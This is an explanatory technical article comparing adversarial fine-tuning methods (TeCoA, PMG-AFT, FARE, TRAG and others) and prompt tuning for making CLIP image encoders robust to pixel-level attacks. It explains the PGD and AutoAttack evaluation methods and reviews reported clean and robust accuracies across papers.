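# Prompt tuning versus adversarial fine-tuning for making CLIP image encoders robust

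## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training moved the vectors of matching pictures and phrases closer together, so CLIP can sort pictures into categories without any labeled examples of them. The user enters the category names and chooses the name whose vector is closest to the picture's.

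CLIP is also easy to fool. Deliberate changes to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make it pick the wrong category. Researchers have defended it in two main ways, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses this division in its survey of the field. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the image encoder's weights by continuing its training on attacked images. Prompt defenses keep the weights of both encoders fixed and train a few extra input vectors, called prompts, also on attacked images. Prompts have far fewer parameters to train, and the question is how much robustness is lost by training only them.

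Prompt tuning and adversarial fine-tuning can be combined, and several papers train prompts on top of an image encoder that has already been adversarially fine-tuned. Below, "standard encoder" means CLIP's image encoder as OpenAI trained it, and "robust encoder" means one whose weights have since been adversarially fine-tuned. Readers need to know which encoder a prompt was used with to interpret its robustness figure.

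### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ matching pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths.

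Write $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, and call the vectors they produce embeddings. To classify an image $x$ into one of $K$ classes, the user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", which gives texts $t_1, \dots, t_K$. CLIP then assigns class $k$ the probability

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

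and predicts the class with the highest value. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that CLIP learned along with its weights. A small $\tau$ makes the probabilities more extreme, but it never changes which class wins.

Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights are the $K$ text embeddings, one per class. The text encoder computes these weights from words, whereas an ordinary linear classifier learns them from labeled images. A defense can therefore change either the image embedding or the class vectors that CLIP compares it with.

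In work on CLIP, "zero-shot" broadly describes tests on whole datasets that the model did not train on, whereas older work in computer vision used it for tests on unseen categories. Papers on robustness use the word the same way as work on CLIP, which can mislead readers, because an encoder with "zero-shot" robustness may well have trained on a million labeled images from a different dataset.

ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 are two image encoders that appear often. Both are Vision Transformers, which divide an image into square patches. The number after the slash is the side length of each patch in pixels.

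### Adversarial images and the budget ε

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$. An adversarial image is a second image $z$ that lies close to $x$ and that CLIP gets wrong:

$$\arg\max_{k} \; \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps it. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a stored image normally has 256 brightness levels per color channel, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows a shift of one level and $4/255$ a shift of four. The cap applies to each value separately, so the attacker can make these small changes to all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel color image at once.

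Nobody can search that space exhaustively. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack for both training and testing. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is large when CLIP gives the correct class a low probability. It goes like this:

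1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value this gives the direction that raises the loss, and how steeply.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: push any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
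5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of steps.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient because the change to each pixel is limited. A small step $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If every $|\delta_i|$ can be at most $\alpha$, the largest possible increase is $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$, which is reached by moving each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient.

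The number of attack steps varies a lot. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3 steps of $2\varepsilon/3$ in training and 100 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ in testing. In training, a pixel that starts at its original value and whose gradient keeps the same sign moves $2\varepsilon/3$ on the first step and overshoots to $4\varepsilon/3$ on the second, and the projection then returns it to $\varepsilon$. The training attack is crude, but it has to be run afresh on every batch.

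### When PGD fails to find the adversarial image

If PGD finds no adversarial example, that is evidence of robustness but not proof, since a better attack might still succeed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points on two small-image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the runs ended at similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

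Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD, as commonly run, could badly overstate robustness. They traced this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, $p(y \mid x)$ is so near 1 that the computed gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow even if an adversarial image lies within the budget. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large enough constant can cause this without changing its decisions. CLIP divides its similarity scores by a temperature, which changes their scale, so the same problem may affect attacks on CLIP.

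Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same on a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and its rival by another gap between scores, so that the overall scale cancels out;
- FAB, another attack that uses gradients;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier's outputs.

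Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers this way and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. The drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Adversarial training, and what each defense trains

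Adversarial training takes the attack and puts it inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under that attack. If we could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough maximum loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the model on the training images. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum. Training alternates between attacking a batch of images with the current parameters and updating the parameters on the attacked images.

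The formula does not specify what $\theta$ must be, and for CLIP the families differ in this choice. All four options below can use the same attack and the same loss, which is cross-entropy over the similarity scores (or over the head's own outputs, in the last row).

| What training changes | Outer problem | What stays fixed | Classes absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the image encoder $\phi$ (adversarial fine-tuning) | $\min_{\phi} \mathbb{E} \max_{\delta} L$ | Text encoder and class texts | Any class with a name |
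| Text prompt: vectors $v$ beside the class name | $\min_{v} \mathbb{E} \max_{\delta} L$ | Both encoders | Any class with a name, if all classes share the same $v$ |
| Visual prompt $u$: pixels added to the image, or tokens inserted into the image encoder | $\min_{u} \mathbb{E} \max_{\delta} L$ | Both encoders and class texts | Any class with a name |
| Linear head: a weight matrix $W$ on top of $\phi(x)$ | $\min_{W} \mathbb{E} \max_{\delta} L$ | Image encoder (the text encoder drops out) | None |

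Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced this loss for CLIP in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and applied it both to the encoder weights and to visual prompts. Li and colleagues extended the idea to text prompts in a method they call Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), which they compare with a visual prompt and a linear head on the same frozen encoders. Later fine-tuning methods also change the loss. PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, adds guidance from the original CLIP. FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels.

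The last column of the table matters because some methods cannot be tested on new classes. A linear head has one row of weights per training class, so it cannot predict a class it was not trained on. A text prompt with separate vectors for each class has the same limitation.

### Two accuracies and three kinds of test

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Images that the model gets wrong without an attack normally count as failures in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

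Measuring robustness requires both clean and robust accuracy, because a small gap between them does not by itself show that a classifier is good. A classifier that always answers "cat" has identical clean and robust accuracy, but it is useless. Less extreme cases, in which a model gives up accuracy for a smaller gap, are common.

Measured robustness also depends on how the training data relates to the test data. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests under three regimes, and other papers use one or more of them.

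In few-shot adaptation, training and testing use the same dataset and the same classes. The number of "shots" is the number of labeled training images per class. For each of 11 datasets, for example, Li and colleagues train on 1, 4 or 16 shots, or on all the available training images, then test on the full test set.

In cross-dataset testing, or zero-shot transfer, researchers train the defense once on a source dataset, nearly always ImageNet (about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes), and test it on others, such as datasets of flowers, aircraft, satellite images and textures. Most of the classes are new, and so is the style of the pictures. Li and colleagues also run a milder variant that keeps ImageNet's classes and changes only the kind of image, for instance from photographs to sketches. Because the classes stay the same, a linear head can also be tested in this variant.

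Base-to-new testing splits the classes of a single dataset into "base" and "new" classes. The defense trains on the base classes and is tested on each group separately. An average over both can hide that a prompt has learned the base classes at the expense of the new ones. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) aim to fix this trade-off in *Learning What Not to Learn*.

Comparing results across these regimes causes much confusion. If a text prompt trained on 16 labeled pictures of each flower species scores higher on flowers than an encoder fine-tuned only on ImageNet, the advantage may come mostly from the labeled flower pictures rather than from tuning a prompt instead of the encoder's weights.

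### What to ask of a reported number

Li and colleagues run their main experiments on an image encoder that had already been fine-tuned with the TeCoA loss. The prompt's contribution is therefore the difference from that encoder's results. A comparison with standard CLIP would also attribute the effect of the fine-tuning to the prompt.

The same method name can refer to encoders trained on different data or with different settings. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA encoder was trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with a 2-step PGD attack, while later work, following Schlarmann and colleagues, retrains it for 2 epochs with 10 steps and a different optimizer. Another fine-tuning method, TGA-ZSR, originally used Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels) for training rather than ImageNet.

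Copying a baseline from one paper's table into another's is not safe, because results may differ even when the descriptions of the setup match. Liu and colleagues and Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, each report results for a TeCoA encoder trained on ImageNet with 2-step PGD at 1/255 and tested with 10-step PGD at 1/255. Their robust accuracies for it on the object dataset Caltech101 differ by more than 13 points, though they agree to within a fraction of a point on unmodified CLIP. Training length differed between the two papers, which may or may not explain the whole gap.

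The perturbation budget ε is chosen separately for training and testing. Xing and colleagues train at 1/255 and test at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues train encoders at 2/255 and 4/255, which they call TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴, and test both at both budgets. Training at a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy, so encoders trained at different budgets can differ in their trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even when the training method is the same.

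Measured robustness depends on the attack. In tests by Xing and colleagues with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the defense TGA-ZSR ranked near the top under 10-step PGD but classified almost no images correctly under AutoAttack. For prompts, it also matters whether the attacker computed gradients through the whole defended system, including the learned prompts, or only through the bare encoder.

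## How do TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE retrain the image encoder?

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all apply adversarial training to the weights of CLIP's image encoder. PGD transforms a training image $x$ into an attacked image $z$, and each update moves the embedding $\phi(z)$ toward a target. The methods differ mostly in their targets. TeCoA uses the text embedding of the correct class. FARE uses the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. PMG-AFT uses the same class text as TeCoA and adds two sets of predictions for the encoder to match. The choice of target largely determines how much of its accuracy on other datasets CLIP keeps after retraining.

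### TeCoA: fitting attacked images to class names

Written out for an attacked image $z$ with correct class $y$, the TeCoA cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

PGD attacks this same loss. With ImageNet as the training set, $K$ is 1,000 and the class texts stay the same throughout.

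The gradient shows what each update does. Let $r$ be the attacked embedding scaled to length 1, and $s_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, scaled the same way. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{TeCoA}}}{\partial r} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(s_y - \sum_{k} p(k \mid z)\, s_k\Big).$$

The update moves the embedding toward the correct class text and away from an average of all the class texts, weighted by the encoder's current probabilities. If the attack has made a beagle look like a foxhound, nearly all of the correction moves the embedding toward "beagle" and away from "foxhound". Concepts outside the 1,000 classes don't appear in the formula.

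In 2022, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reported an average robustness gain of more than 31 points over the standard encoder across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. In a 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, however, fine-tuning with the TeCoA loss on Tiny-ImageNet lowered average clean accuracy from 60.0% to 47.0%. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the encoder's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they attributed the lost accuracy to overfitting.

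### PMG-AFT: adding the original model's predictions

Their remedy, PMG-AFT, keeps the TeCoA loss and adds two terms:

$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_{\text{org}}(z)\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

$P$ is the list of class probabilities from the encoder being trained, and $P_{\text{org}}$ is the list from the original CLIP. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one list is from another, and is zero when they match. The $\alpha$ term penalizes differences between the encoder's predictions and the original model's, and the $\beta$ term penalizes differences between the encoder's predictions on attacked and clean images. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. PGD still maximizes only the TeCoA loss.

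The original CLIP also receives the attacked image. At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the attack fools both and the $\alpha$ term is zero. As the encoders diverge, an image built to fool the new one presumably fools the original less often, which would make the original's output a more useful target. The later methods described below avoid this problem by giving the original CLIP the clean image.

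Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, adding the loss terms one at a time. The averages below cover 16 datasets, and robust accuracy was measured with 10-step PGD at 1/255.

| Loss | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA loss alone | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| With the original model's predictions | 58.3 | 28.4 |
| With the clean predictions as well | 55.7 | 32.0 |

The term for the original model's predictions recovers most of the lost clean accuracy but adds little robustness. The term for clean predictions improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 2.6 points.

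The PGD attack used for these robust figures was weak, since even the undefended standard encoder scored 17.4% under it. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the standard encoder scored 1.7%, the TeCoA encoder 10.3% and the PMG-AFT encoder 17.9%. PMG-AFT's lead grew, but robust accuracy was much lower than under PGD.

Wang and colleagues also tried matching embeddings instead of predictions, but squared-error matching did worse, with 38.3% clean and 22.9% robust accuracy. This result may not carry over to FARE, which trains only by matching embeddings. In Wang and colleagues' version, the target was again the original model's output on the attacked image, and the TeCoA loss was still pulling the image embeddings toward the class names.

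### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues object to two properties of the TeCoA loss. First, it fits the encoder to one fixed set of class texts, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. They blame this for the drop in clean accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet. Second, the loss ignores the length of the embedding, so training could rescale each image's embedding by a different factor without changing the loss. Zero-shot classification ignores the length too, but vision-language assistants built on CLIP use the unnormalized embedding, so a change in length can make them perform worse.

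FARE replaces the class texts with the original embedding of the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE uses PGD to search for the perturbation that moves an image's embedding furthest from the one the original CLIP gave the clean image, then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. The loss requires no labels or texts, and it penalizes changes in the embedding's length as well as its direction. As the loss approaches zero, the new encoder's embeddings of clean images also approach the original ones, because the maximum is taken over a set of images $z$ that includes the clean image, $z = x$.

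Why should a small distance between embeddings preserve zero-shot classification? Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the reason. For any image $x$ and any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2,$$

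where $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. The proof is short. Write $a = \phi_{\text{FT}}(x)$, $b = \phi_{\text{org}}(x)$ and $d = \|a - b\|$.

1. A cosine is the inner product of two vectors of length 1. The two cosines share the same text vector, so they can differ by at most $\big\|\frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|}\big\|$.
2. Split that difference into $\frac{a-b}{\|a\|}$ and $b\big(\frac{1}{\|a\|} - \frac{1}{\|b\|}\big)$. The first part has length $d/\|a\|$.
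3. The second part has length $\big|\|b\| - \|a\|\big|/\|a\|$. Two vectors' lengths cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so this is also at most $d/\|a\|$.
4. Together that makes $2d/\|a\|$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives $2d/\|b\|$, and the smaller of the two is the bound.

For example, if fine-tuning moves an embedding by 5% of its original length, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. This answers the objection about fixed class texts, since the bound doesn't depend on which texts the user picks later. The proof requires only that $a$ is a vector, so the bound also holds if we replace $a$ with the attacked embedding $\phi_{\text{FT}}(z)$.

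The theorem doesn't guarantee that predictions stay the same, so whether FARE preserves accuracy has to be measured. If every similarity can shift by 0.1, the top class is certain to stay on top only if it leads by more than 0.2. On 10,000 ImageNet images, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured an average CLIP similarity of only 0.285 between an image and the text of its correct class, which leaves little room for a lead that large.

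Measurements of the embeddings support the criticism. Using 500 ImageNet images and a ViT-L/14, Schlarmann and colleagues found that training with the TeCoA loss at 2/255 moved clean embeddings by an average squared distance of 236.9, against 32.7 for FARE. FARE was bound to do well because this measure is close to its own training loss, and squared distance mixes changes in length with changes in direction. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* measures direction alone, using clean images from 15 datasets outside ImageNet and a ViT-B/32. Converted to cosines, the average similarity between an image's embeddings before and after training is 0.92 for FARE, 0.82 for PMG-AFT and 0.78 for the TeCoA encoder. So the TeCoA loss also considerably changes the direction of embeddings, which classification uses.

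### Accuracy on the same encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with two versions of the TeCoA encoder, all ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet at 1/255. One version was the original release. They trained the other themselves with new settings picked using the FARE loss. Both recipes run 20 attack steps per training image in total. They tested with AutoAttack's two PGD variants, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset. The last four columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

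| Encoder (ViT-B/32) | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 1/255 | Others clean | Others at 1/255 | Others at 2/255 | Others at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, original | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 9.8 |
| TeCoA, retuned | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |

Retuning the training settings alone raised the TeCoA encoder's ImageNet accuracy by 15.7 points on clean images and 17.4 points under attack. On the other datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and did not improve robustness. If a new method beats the original TeCoA encoder on ImageNet, much of its lead may therefore come from better training settings. The original encoder is a fairer baseline for zero-shot transfer.

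On datasets other than ImageNet, FARE keeps 7.4 points more clean accuracy than the retuned TeCoA encoder and is just as robust at the perturbation budget used in training. At larger budgets, its robust accuracy is more than 6 points lower. On ImageNet, the TeCoA encoder is far ahead, as expected, because it is the only one trained on ImageNet's labels.

Smaller choices, such as the learning rate, also affect accuracy. For a ViT-B/32 trained at 4/255, multiplying FARE's learning rate by ten lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4% and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 21.9% to 23.8%. These changes are about as large as many of the differences between published methods.

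The paper's main experiments use the larger ViT-L/14 and two training budgets. The results are again averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, under the same attacks.

| Encoder (ViT-L/14) | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
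| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Raising the training perturbation budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points for both FARE and TeCoA. FARE gains 11.9 points of robustness against attacks at 4/255 and 2.8 points at 2/255. TeCoA gains only 4.9 points at 4/255 and loses 1.3 at 2/255, so the larger budget is a poor choice for TeCoA unless strong attacks are the main concern. FARE trained at 4/255 is more accurate than TeCoA trained at 2/255, both on clean images and under attacks of either size.

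FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the 4/255 column, when both encoders are trained at 4/255, is less reliable. It comes almost entirely from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with two classes, tumor and no tumor. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under either attack, which is what an encoder would get by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

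Schlarmann and colleagues did not test PMG-AFT. The best source for comparing all three methods is the October 2026 rerun in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. It fine-tunes ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and attacks with AutoAttack's two PGD variants, at 20 steps each. The averages cover 16 datasets, including ImageNet, and each encoder is attacked at the perturbation budget used in its training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

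| Budget in training and testing | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.3 / 38.4 | 59.6 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 38.7 |
| 2/255 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 54.1 / 32.0 | 57.1 / 29.3 |
| 3/255 | 42.9 / 18.9 | 46.3 / 22.6 | 52.5 / 22.8 |
| 4/255 | 37.5 / 14.0 | 42.0 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 17.9 |

FARE has the best clean accuracy at every budget. PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE at 1/255 and 2/255, but not at 3/255, where its clean accuracy is also 6 points lower.

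The results also depend on the encoder architecture. On a ViT-B/16 at 2/255, FARE leads PMG-AFT on both measures, but on a ResNet-101 (an older, convolutional type of image encoder), PMG-AFT has 27.7% robust accuracy and FARE has 20.3%.

The rerun used the same tests for every method, but each method kept its own training settings. The TeCoA encoder trained for 10 epochs and reached only 55.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, so this looks like the original recipe rather than the retuned one. Retuning would probably close only some of the gap. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used the retuned recipe on a ViT-B/16 at 4/255 and measured 43.3% clean and 21.8% robust accuracy for the TeCoA encoder, averaged over 16 datasets other than ImageNet. PMG-AFT, with its original settings, scored 43.1% and 23.6%, and FARE scored 50.3% and 22.4%. As in the rerun, the methods are close in robustness at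 this budget, and FARE is well ahead on clean images.

### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Reruns by other groups deserve more weight than a new method's own comparison, as the results for TGA-ZSR show. This method tries to preserve which parts of an image the original CLIP attends to for a given text. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported robust accuracy 23.84 points above FARE's. But both methods score 29.3% in the 2026 rerun at 2/255, and in the 2025 rerun at 4/255 TGA-ZSR scores 10.3% to FARE's 22.4%. The groups that did the reruns were also promoting their own methods, but they had no stake in whether TGA-ZSR or FARE ranked higher.

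The newer methods mostly combine the ingredients above: a supervised loss that uses text, and some tie to the original model.

**QT-AFT**, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adds a text term to the FARE loss but takes the text from a caption of about 50 words that another AI model wrote for each ImageNet image. With $c$ as the image's own caption and $c_j$ running over the captions in the batch, it minimizes

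$$\big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 - \lambda \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(c_j))/\tau\big)}, \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

The argument for using captions is that QT-AFT's training attack removes more of the image content they describe. Clean ImageNet images have an average similarity of 0.313 to their captions. An attack on the TeCoA loss lowers this only to 0.203, because it concentrates on the class name. An attack on FARE's loss lowers it to 0.157, and one on the QT-AFT loss lowers it to 0.091.

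*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 51.6% clean accuracy and 25.8% robust accuracy for a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet with captions, using AutoAttack's cross-entropy and DLR losses at 4/255 to measure robustness. Replacing the captions with class names lowers these figures to 49.7% and 23.3%, so the captions help. FARE, which uses no text, reaches 50.3% and 22.4%.

Results are less clear on the larger ViT-L/14, where QT-AFT has 2.6 points higher clean accuracy than FARE but slightly lower robust accuracy, 24.7% against 25.5%. The order in robust accuracy again depends on the PCAM dataset, where FARE scores 48.0% with and without an attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT would be ahead by 0.8 points.

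**AGFT** drops the correct label altogether. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, train the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image when it receives the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{AGFT}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p(k \mid z), \qquad q_k = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\gamma \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

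The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes the target less confident without changing the order of the classes. The softened target is meant to keep information that a hard label discards, such as how much a particular beagle looks like a foxhound, without requiring the encoder to be as confident on attacked images as CLIP is on clean ones.

Trained on ImageNet and tested on 15 datasets that include it, AGFT averages 61.4% clean accuracy and 46.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 1/255, compared with 59.2% and 41.7% for PMG-AFT. AGFT's drawback is that its encoder also learns the original model's mistakes. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 60.1%, close to the standard encoder's 59.5%, while the TeCoA encoder reaches 63.5%.

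**AdvFLYP**, the method from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* by Xing and colleagues, changes the training data. It trains on CLIP's original task of matching images with captions, using pairs from the web with attacked images, and adds training terms that keep the embeddings and predictions close to the original model's. In the 2026 rerun, a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned this way on CC3M, a set of captioned web images, averages 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 59.4% and 30.1% for FARE trained on the same images. The AdvFLYP figures come from a competitor. Most methods that the rerun trained on both CC3M and ImageNet scored lower with CC3M, which gives little reason to prefer web images for classification. However, the test favors ImageNet, since one of the 16 datasets is ImageNet itself and two more are versions of it in altered styles.

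**TRAG**, the method that the rerun was there to introduce, starts from an analysis of the ties themselves. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the attacked embedding and the original clean one, both scaled to length 1. FARE's penalty, in this scaled form, is $\|\Delta r\|^2$, which treats all directions alike. A penalty on changed predictions is, for small changes, approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2} \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \big((s_i - s_j)^\top \Delta r\big)^2,$$

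where $p_i$ is the original model's probability for class $i$. Changes count only along differences between class texts, weighted by the product of the two probabilities. For two classes at 50% each the product is 0.25, but for 99% and 1% it is about 0.01. So when CLIP is confident about an image, matching its predictions barely restrains the embedding.

TRAG is meant to find meaningful directions that aren't limited to the given classes. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it calculates how the text embedding would respond to small changes in the input word vectors. It puts a heavier penalty on directions in which the text embedding moves a lot, on the theory that related concepts lie there. For each image, TRAG averages these penalties over the class names, weighted by the original CLIP's probabilities, to get a matrix $M_x$. It then adds $15\,\Delta r^\top M_x \Delta r$ to the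 TeCoA loss.

The rerun at 2/255 includes all these methods except AdvFLYP and uses a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The "similarity" column is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of clean images from before and after fine-tuning, and "kept" is the share of the standard encoder's correct predictions that remain correct under attack. Both columns exclude ImageNet.

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Similarity | Kept (%) |
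|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | 0.78 | 34.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1 | 32.0 | 0.82 | 42.6 |
| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | 0.92 | 39.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.6 | 29.3 | 0.67 | 36.7 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 29.9 | 0.91 | 40.5 |
| AGFT | 56.4 | 33.6 | 0.70 | 45.0 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | 0.88 | 46.3 |

TRAG has the best averages, but part of its lead comes from ImageNet, on which it trained with labels. Without ImageNet, its lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7, and its lead over AGFT in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0. On a ViT-L/14, TRAG reaches 70.8% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy at the same budget.

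Most of the improvement over FARE seems to come from adding the TeCoA loss back to a FARE-style penalty and from different training settings. When *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* replaces $M_x$ with the plain penalty $\|\Delta r\|^2$ and keeps the rest of its training pipeline, it reaches 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy. This is within a point of the full method, and the robust accuracy is 5 points above FARE's published result. The text encoder's responses therefore add only about a point.

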